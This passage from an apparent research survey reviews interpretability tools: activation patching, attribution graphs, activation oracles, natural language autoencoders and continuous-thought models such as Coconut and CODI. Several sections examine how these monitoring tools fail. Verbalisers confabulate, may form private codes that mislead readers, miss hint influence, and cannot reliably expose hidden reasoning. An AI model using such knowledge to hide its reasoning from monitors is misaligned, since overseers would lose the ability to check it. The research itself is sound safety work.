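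Let the activations be A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Copying all of A into B has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at zero. But suppose a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activation is

$$B+\big(v\cdot A-v\cdot B\big)v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer can change. The patch has switched on a dormant pathway by using a difference that normally has no effect.

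Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every such result with the result of patching the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, patching along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), whose effect cancels that of (0, 1).

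Their main target is distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match the effect of changing the entire input, rather than to produce the largest possible effect. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a method has found the model's own representation.

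Makelov and colleagues still think patching along directions can work. They found one direction that seemed to carry the position of a name, and supported this finding with further evidence about the components that produced and used the direction. They also consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer "Sally", but not that an attention head attended to this word because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

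The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the correct option, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the model gave its answer because those features were suppressed.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining each attention score as a sum of interactions between pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. Kamath and colleagues later developed this approach in their work on tracing attention. It adds a lot of detail, since a hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs.

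### Automation and longer reasoning

Ameisen and colleagues say that an attribution graph takes a lot of time and effort to understand, and much recent work tries to reduce this. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes and displays graphs and lets users test them by changing features. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits of neurons, groups them and describes the groups automatically. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sorts features into groups called supernodes, otherwise a lot of manual work. The paper also gives a first demonstration of using this method to search broadly for interesting graphs. However, the method ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, and the paper tests it on only one model.

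A good label doesn't show that the graph is correct, so automated descriptions still need to be tested with interventions. The tests have mostly used short prompts. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* studies short factual prompts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and does not claim that its method will work unchanged on long chains of thought or larger models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that process images, but human experts still work out the final circuit.

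Long chains of thought are hard to analyze because each graph explains only one token. A thousand-token chain would need a thousand graphs, and someone would have to connect them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens and combining the results into a compact graph for each sentence. This method could miss a step that happens at an unselected token, such as the line break in the rhyming couplet.

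*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how the probability of each written step depends on the steps before it. In tests on four reasoning models, this method matched the models' behaviour better than alternative methods did. It can handle a long text because it doesn't break the activations into features, but for the same reason it can't identify an intermediate step the model never wrote down.

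## Training language models to describe activations in words

Some researchers train a language model, called a verbaliser, to describe another model's activations in ordinary text. Sentences can express relationships that a list of tokens or dictionary features leaves out, such as who bit whom. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a fluent one may be false.

### From patched prompts to activation oracles

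The simplest approach requires no training. Patchscopes, the 2024 method that Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions, copies an activation into a prompt that calls for a description of it. Models can interpret activations this way to some extent, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, fine-tuning a model for the task works much better.

LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. In one training example, the user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers save activations from the conversation and ask the fine-tuned model how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer because the instruction determines it.

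Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including yes-or-no questions and predicting the tokens around an activation. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, the software adds the activation h to the placeholder's own activation r:

$$r\;\to\;r+\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

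The scaling gives the added vector the same length as r, whichever layer h came from. These oracles could answer questions about information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though their training included no activations from fine-tuned models.

Activation oracles are less reliable on other tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave vague answers, or confident but false ones when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on questions that can't be answered from nearby text alone.

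Researchers can train LatentQA and activation oracles only on questions whose answers they already know. They can look up what a prompt said or which word came next, but they have no correct answers for questions about a model's unstated plans. Users have to hope that skill at the first kind of question carries over to the second. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian could answer yes because that is plausible.

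### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from z alone. Training requires no questions or known answers. It rewards accurate reconstruction, as with a sparse autoencoder, but an NLA's middle layer is English text.

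Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert its last activation into an estimate, ĥ. The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and minimise the average squared error:

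$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{average}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathrm{average}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Without further training, a copy of the target model responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such inputs. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor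 learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

The main training then uses reinforcement learning and no longer needs summaries. In the NLAs for open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor produces an estimate from each one.
3. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write the kind of description that led to a smaller error.
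4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its own error.

Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires z to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. A penalty therefore discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from the style it learned in the warm start. In simplified form, the verbaliser maximises

$$\mathrm{average}\big(-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V\,\Vert\,V_0)$$

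Here V stands for its current next-token probabilities and V₀ for those just after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This training raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Chalnev (2026) had independently developed a very similar method on Qwen3-8B and published it in March in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. His warm start used LatentQA questions and token prediction instead of summaries. He described the output as mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

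NLAs take a lot of compute to run as well as to train. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

### Changing a planned rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on the rhyming couplet in which an earlier Claude model had chosen "rabbit" before starting the second line. They gave the first line to Claude Opus 4.6 and had the NLA describe the model's activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this reflected a plan the model was using, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".

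They passed both versions through the reconstructor, R, and used the difference between the results to steer the model at the line break:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{mouse}})-R(z_{\text{rabbit}}),\qquad h\;\to\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When α was 0.5 or higher, making the added vector at least half as long as the original activation, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

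The word "mouse" appears in the edited description, so the steering might make the model more likely to say "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. This made odd answers much more common, even though the edit contained no odd number. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward.

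Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker interpretation. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that says even numbers lose points. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that the activation is a belief rather than, say, a representation of the instructions. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

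### True themes and invented details

The description of the poem also contains the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations, and they tend to fit the subject of the text. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. About 64% of this NLA's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

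Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They tested this rule by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. The rule helps filter out random inventions, but neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context and could lead the NLA to the same wrong guess. The test also covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can check, so it can't show how reliable the rule is for claims about what the model is thinking.

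The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training in Anthropic's models, even though such claims should be useless to the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved on three smaller open models. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This measure is strict, because a correct statement about a planned rhyme would also count as unsupported if the word hadn't appeared yet.

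A description can identify a text even when most of its specific statements are wrong. Given only the description, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Suppose a verbaliser wrote "cat" wherever it should have written "dog", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but anyone reading the descriptions would be misled. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved this for any consistent relabelling π that can be undone. If the new reconstructor R′ first reverses the relabelling, then

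$$R'(\pi(z))=R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))=R(z)$$

Every reconstruction score stays the same, so no score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much the warm start matters in practice. They first added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary in the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish one activation from another. Next, they had Claude fill the summaries with false statements related to the text:

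| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Here "plausible" means that a claim is true of the text. The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though nearly everything it wrote was false. Even the normal NLA's share of true claims, initially 21%, fell during reinforcement learning.

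A few correct words may be enough to produce a high score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A high score could also arise if the false statements vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of the claims, though this is a lower limit because the test wasn't very sensitive. Reconstruction collapsed when the description's content words were masked but suffered little when the whole description was paraphrased, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the description's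 gist.

It is less clear whether NLAs also use private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. This makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely, but a code that swaps "dog" and "cat" would survive translation, so these tests wouldn't detect it. A better test is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that was trained separately and so can't have learned the code. Dingeto did this with small NLAs trained on artificial data. All five standard training runs had produced codes in which reconstruction depended on certain false words, and with the separate reconstructor that dependence mostly disappeared. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Both NLAs had trouble distinguishing true accounts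 from false ones, so private codes can't fully explain that problem.

### Reading hidden steps or guessing the context

Because a verbaliser is itself a capable language model, Chalnev points out that if it can infer the original maths problem from an activation, it might solve the problem while writing the description. The description would then contain a solution that wasn't in the activation. A verbaliser can also miss information that is present. When Chalnev gave his target model multiplications with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions contained the exact answer, but a linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time.

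Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, tested three of Anthropic's released NLAs on the easy competition problems from Greenblatt's earlier work. The models had to answer immediately, and the verbaliser received the activation at the last token before the answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For those 45, the description mentioned the model's answer 84% of the time but clearly identified it as the answer only 42% of the time. Only 16% of the descriptions looked anything like a chain of thought. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was nearly useless.

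Even a convincing description might be a guess. Hu and Greenblatt asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statement, without seeing any activations. A single invented description was usually worse for reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was about as good. In one case, Gemma's description suggested that it had wrongly looked for a Carmichael number, which fitted its wrong answer, but Claude Opus could guess the same mistake without the description. Editing the mistake out of the description and steering with the difference made Gemma answer correctly, but a steering direction from another problem also worked 17% of the time.

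The NLAs may not be precise enough for this task. When Hu and Greenblatt changed only the price of a soup can in a problem, the average activation across the versions was a better estimate of each version's activation than the NLA's reconstruction in all three models. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the differences between versions. Hu and Greenblatt also suggest that models of this size may not do much hidden reasoning, in which case there would be little of it for even a perfect verbaliser to describe.

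Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions help a reader reject a false account of a conversation. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several rivals with one or two details changed. Another model then ranked the accounts using either the NLA descriptions or the transcript. A score of 0% meant it ranked them no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. It scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B with the descriptions, compared with 92–100% with the transcript.

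A monitor can read a conversation's transcript, but the transcript doesn't reveal whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Detecting that was the more important test. Denamganaï checked whether the hint had caused the answer by running the model again without it. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions never mentioned the hint. The blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* similarly found that NLAs can mention an influence without showing whether it changed the outcome.

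### Attempts to make the descriptions more reliable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already warned that their training doesn't require descriptions to be faithful. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and confirming them with other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives similar advice but also describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read only the announcement could treat a description as testimony, or an omission from it as proof of innocence.

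In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task by also giving it a noisy copy of the activation and having it remove the noise. Without this copy, an informative description may earn no extra reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly narrows this to the first two. The average is zero both before and after, so the description doesn't lower the expected error of any single guess of length 1. But if the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description helps by ruling out (0, 1).

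Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of ordinary NLAs but contained fewer unsupported or contradicted claims:

| Target model | Ordinary NLA, retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most of the claims still lacked support, which isn't surprising, since the new reward doesn't check them against the text either.

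Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that linear probes can detect chosen kinds of content in its activations. Developers can then use a probe to check what the verbaliser writes. On a model with 160 million parameters, a separately trained probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. But developers would have to change how they train their models, and they could check only the content they had chosen in advance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies NLAs to the difference between a model's activations and those of its fine-tuned version, so that the description focuses on what fine-tuning changed.

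Dan Mossing, one of the inventors of NLAs, returned to the problem in November. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B instead of one, along with a weighted mix of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, they also had Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used such a reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague.

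They also found that descriptions can contain information the target model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's author from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. The essay did contain the information, however, and Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the language much more accurately from the essay.

None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, though Denamganaï's probe did find such information in two other models. On maths problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately, the descriptions at first became more likely to name a plausible solution method, then less likely as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing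 suggest that naming the method may help reconstruction too little, so the verbaliser gradually uses its limited space for other details.

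## Models trained to reason in continuous thoughts

Researchers developed probes, lenses, patching and verbalisers mainly on models that can also write out their reasoning. Continuous-thought models are a harder test for these tools because vectors replace the written reasoning. However, nearly all the continuous-thought models that researchers have examined learned from written solutions, which affects what anyone can read in their thoughts.

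### How Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions

To build Coconut, Hao and colleagues first train a model to write out its solutions. They then remove the written steps from the front, one stage at a time, and put continuous thoughts in their place. With one thought per step, a three-step solution goes through these forms:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
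| 1 | thought, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | thought, thought, step 3, answer |
| 3 | thought, thought, thought, answer |

At each stage, training scores the model only on the remaining words, so a thought doesn't have to resemble the step it replaced as long as it helps the model predict what comes later. Training can adjust the thoughts because they are vectors, and a small change in one produces a small, measurable change in the answer's probability. The choice of a written token can't be changed by small amounts in this way. The disadvantage is that each thought depends on the one before it, so training on n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes in a row.

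The model also needs a rule for when to stop. Hao and colleagues tried both a trained classifier and a fixed number of thoughts. Both methods worked about equally well, so the researchers used the fixed number.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspect that a model forgets earlier lessons as it moves through Coconut's stages, and they train everything at once instead. One network plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the solution and the answer. As the student, it sees only the question, produces six thoughts and then answers. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first two measure how badly the network predicts the text in each role. The third compares the activations in the two roles at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", across all M layers:

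$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\frac1M\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\big|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}}-h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\big|$$

The teacher has processed the whole solution when it reaches the colon, and the student has to produce a similar activation using only its thoughts. Training holds the teacher's activation fixed in this comparison and adjusts only the student's. Shen and colleagues also delete the last step of every written solution. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its activation would contain little of the reasoning.

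### From GPT-2 to 8 billion parameters

The early experiments used the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles. They designed one set, ProsQA, to require search. Each puzzle lists facts about invented categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which of two categories Tom belongs to. The facts form a graph with many paths that don't lead to the answer. The table gives the published accuracies. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reproduced them to within six points in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026).

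| How GPT-2 answers | GSM8K | PrOntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| After written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| After Coconut's thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than the model that wrote out its steps, which often followed a wrong path or invented a link. On arithmetic, Coconut scored almost nine points lower. CODI nearly closed the arithmetic gap in tests by Shen and colleagues on GPT-2, scoring 43.7% against 44.1% for written steps, and it was about 2.7 times as fast as writing them out.

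Latent methods fell behind written steps again in larger models. With Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 55.6% and written steps 61.6%. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compares methods on the 3-billion-parameter version, where written steps scored 72.4%, CODI 59.5% and Coconut 45.3%. The best latent method in its comparison, KaVa, scored 65.7%.

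Some studies have used still larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses models with up to 4 billion parameters. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, trained both designs on Qwen3-8B. CODI scored 62.1% on GSM8K and Coconut scored 50.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model using continuous thoughts therefore did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model writing its steps, though the comparison is rough because the training differed between studies.

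### Answers that survive without the thoughts

A simple way to find out whether a model needs its thoughts is to take them away by making it answer straight after the question. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this with GPT-2:

| Model | Task | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | ProsQA | 80.0% | 80.0% |
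| Coconut | GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | GSM8K | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The continuous thoughts contributed almost nothing on the puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same on both sets of logic puzzles, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it to settle on an answer.

Coconut's advantage over ordinary GPT-2 on ProsQA seems to come from its training rather than its thoughts. The GPT-2 model that answers immediately had never seen a worked solution, while Coconut had trained on thousands. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each use the same weights to answer immediately, after thoughts or after written steps. On the logic puzzles, immediate answers scored within 0.4 points of answers after thoughts.

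In the same comparison on arithmetic, thoughts improved accuracy by 5.9 points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and slightly reduced it in the other two. Accuracy was 3.5 to 29.3 points higher with written steps than with thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the three-way design from an earlier experiment with CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, in which thoughts added 4.9 points. The gains in both experiments are far below the 24.7 points that Shen and colleagues measured against a separately trained model.

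Yet GPT-2 does much worse at arithmetic when its thoughts are removed. This is probably because a model that always gets six thoughts learns to do part of the calculation in them, even though it could have learned to do much of it elsewhere. A removal test measures how much a model depends on its thoughts, which can be more than it gains from having them. Aswal and colleagues trained a version of Coconut that mixed up the stages, and it scored 30.8% on arithmetic with its thoughts and 39.1% without them.

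### Whether one thought holds several options

Hao and colleagues believed that Coconut had learned to keep several options open in a single thought. They stopped it after a few thoughts, made it write the remaining steps and measured the probability of each possible next category. Early on, several categories had substantial probability, but after more thoughts it concentrated on fewer. Zhu and colleagues later built on this idea by proving that a transformer can store a whole search frontier in one thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret Coconut's probabilities differently. In their own models, the category that the first thought favoured was already the final answer.

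Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for multiple options in three kinds of model. The first was an ordinary model, QwQ-32B, using a method named Soft Thinking that requires no training. Instead of choosing one token, it feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tilde e=\sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

Averaging token embeddings puts several options into the input by construction. But replacing the average with the embedding of the single most likely token barely changed the model's activations. The activations with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. One reason is that a single token usually dominated the average. The typical uncertainty was about that of a 95–5 choice between two tokens, and the alternatives were often just different punctuation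 marks.

The second model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on ProsQA with Coconut's training stages. In the logit lens, the final answer ranked highest from the start, with no movement through the graph. In a model that wrote its steps, the next category on the path ranked highest at first, and the answer did so only at the end. The Coconut model was 99.0% accurate with its continuous thoughts and 96.6% without them.

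Only the third kind of model, small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, showed signs of representing several options at once. In shallow models, the thoughts assigned a high probability to the correct next category and some probability to its neighbours.

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
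| Without | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think deeper models have enough capacity to learn shortcuts. The paths are only a few steps long, so a 12-layer model may be able to trace one in a single pass, while a two-layer model can't. Pretraining seems to matter too. When they fed the pretrained Qwen2-1.5B an equal mixture of random tokens, its last layers concentrated on very few candidates, while those of the same network with random weights did not.

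A trained model can therefore learn the frontier in the theorem, but the evidence comes from models with two to four layers. A larger model might learn it on puzzles too long to solve in one forward pass, but these experiments didn't include such puzzles.

### Recovering arithmetic steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable steps only in arithmetic because their models barely used thoughts on the logic puzzles. They applied the unembedding to each thought and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Carmen takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the top tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

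A search program counted a solution as found if every result appeared after the numbers used to compute it. When the program could take numbers from both the question and the thoughts, it found a correct solution for 93% of the problems this model got right, and for 65–71% with the other three models. Using the thoughts alone, it found one for 65% with this model and 8–17% with the others, which mostly stored results and not the numbers they came from. Solutions borrowed from other problems appeared at most 8% of the time, so the matches were not due to chance. When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution in 24–36% of cases.

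This search works only if someone already knows the solution. For 460 problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also reconstructed the steps without a known solution. They listed calculations that could have produced the top number in each thought, then changed a number in the question to see whether the thought changed to match. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen finishes 6 crosswords, the thought that showed 30 should show 60. They could reconstruct a solution for 93% of the problems the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on problems the model got wrong. The checks show that the thoughts track the calculation, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model's answer depends on the thoughts.

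The earlier CODI experiment did test this. On three-step problems, the model stored the first two results in its third and fifth thoughts. Replacing these with thoughts from problems with different intermediate results lowered its accuracy, while thoughts from problems with the same results left it unchanged. Patching a new second result into the fifth thought sometimes produced the matching answer, and did so much more often than patching in a random vector. All the problems came from 20 templates with exactly two intermediate results, so the experimenters always knew which thoughts to examine. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Liang and Pan found CODI didn't store the middle results of longer chains on another task.

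Chang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map on 1,000 problems to predict, from a thought, the activation at the end of the matching written step. The map's output had a cosine similarity to that activation 0.61 higher than the unchanged thought did. They conclude that thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. But a trained map can also learn what all solution steps have in common, and only a comparison with mismatched problems could rule this out.

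Their interventions suggest a weaker conclusion:

| Change to the thoughts | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Nudge an early thought to favour the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Swap in all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Swap in a written solution from another problem | 95.0% |

Nudging an early thought can clearly steer the model, but the nudge follows the direction that most increases the correct answer's probability, so it doesn't show that thoughts normally have this effect. If the thoughts contained the reasoning behind the answer, swapping all of them should have had an effect closer to that of swapping a written solution.

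### The same patterns without any feedback

Aswal and colleagues tested whether readable patterns are specific to continuous thoughts. They trained a control model through Coconut's stages but replaced the thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so nothing fed back from one position to the next. On ProsQA, the control showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, intermediate results could be read from its positions more often than from CODI's thoughts, although it solved only 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%.

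The control shows that a search-like pattern isn't enough to establish that the model uses the fed-back thoughts to search. The intermediate results may still be useful. A transformer can calculate at any extra position, as the experiments with filler tokens showed, and removing the fixed tokens lowered the control's arithmetic score by five points.

Aswal and colleagues then used patching to measure how much the thoughts influence the answer. They ran each model on a question with a different answer and restored activations from the original question. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts did nothing to bring back the original answer. On arithmetic, restoring individual thoughts had small effects, but in Coconut and CODI, restoring all six together did more to bring back the original answer than restoring any other part of the input.

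They describe this influence as a matter of degree, because a model's thoughts can affect its answers even if it can do the task without them. On ProsQA, strongly amplifying the most sensitive directions in Coconut's thoughts changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. However, the amplification went up to 100 times normal strength, and Grant and colleagues had warned that such unusual activations can trigger pathways a model doesn't ordinarily use.

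### Thoughts that come with a decoder

Ouali and colleagues built a model, FLaRe, whose thoughts can be turned back into text. First, an encoder learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to rebuild the solution from them. These eight vectors are the thought. A second model then learns to produce a suitable thought from the question alone, using flow matching, a technique that turns random noise into the desired result in small steps. During training, the researchers mix noise ε with the encoded solution z in different proportions:

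$$z_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,z$$

The model takes the mixture and the question as input and predicts the direction z − ε, which leads from the noise to the solution. To answer a new question, it starts from pure noise and takes up to 20 steps, predicting the direction again at each step. If a coordinate starts at 2 and should end at 6, four perfect steps would each add 1. The same model then uses the finished thought to produce the answer. The decoder can separately write the thought out for a person to inspect.

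With 1 billion parameters, FLaRe solved 59.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 62.5% for reasoning in written steps. With only two steps, it still solved 57.4% and took a quarter of the time. Increasing each thought from eight vectors to 32 made the decoder's reconstructions more accurate, but the model then had more detail to generate and solved far fewer problems.

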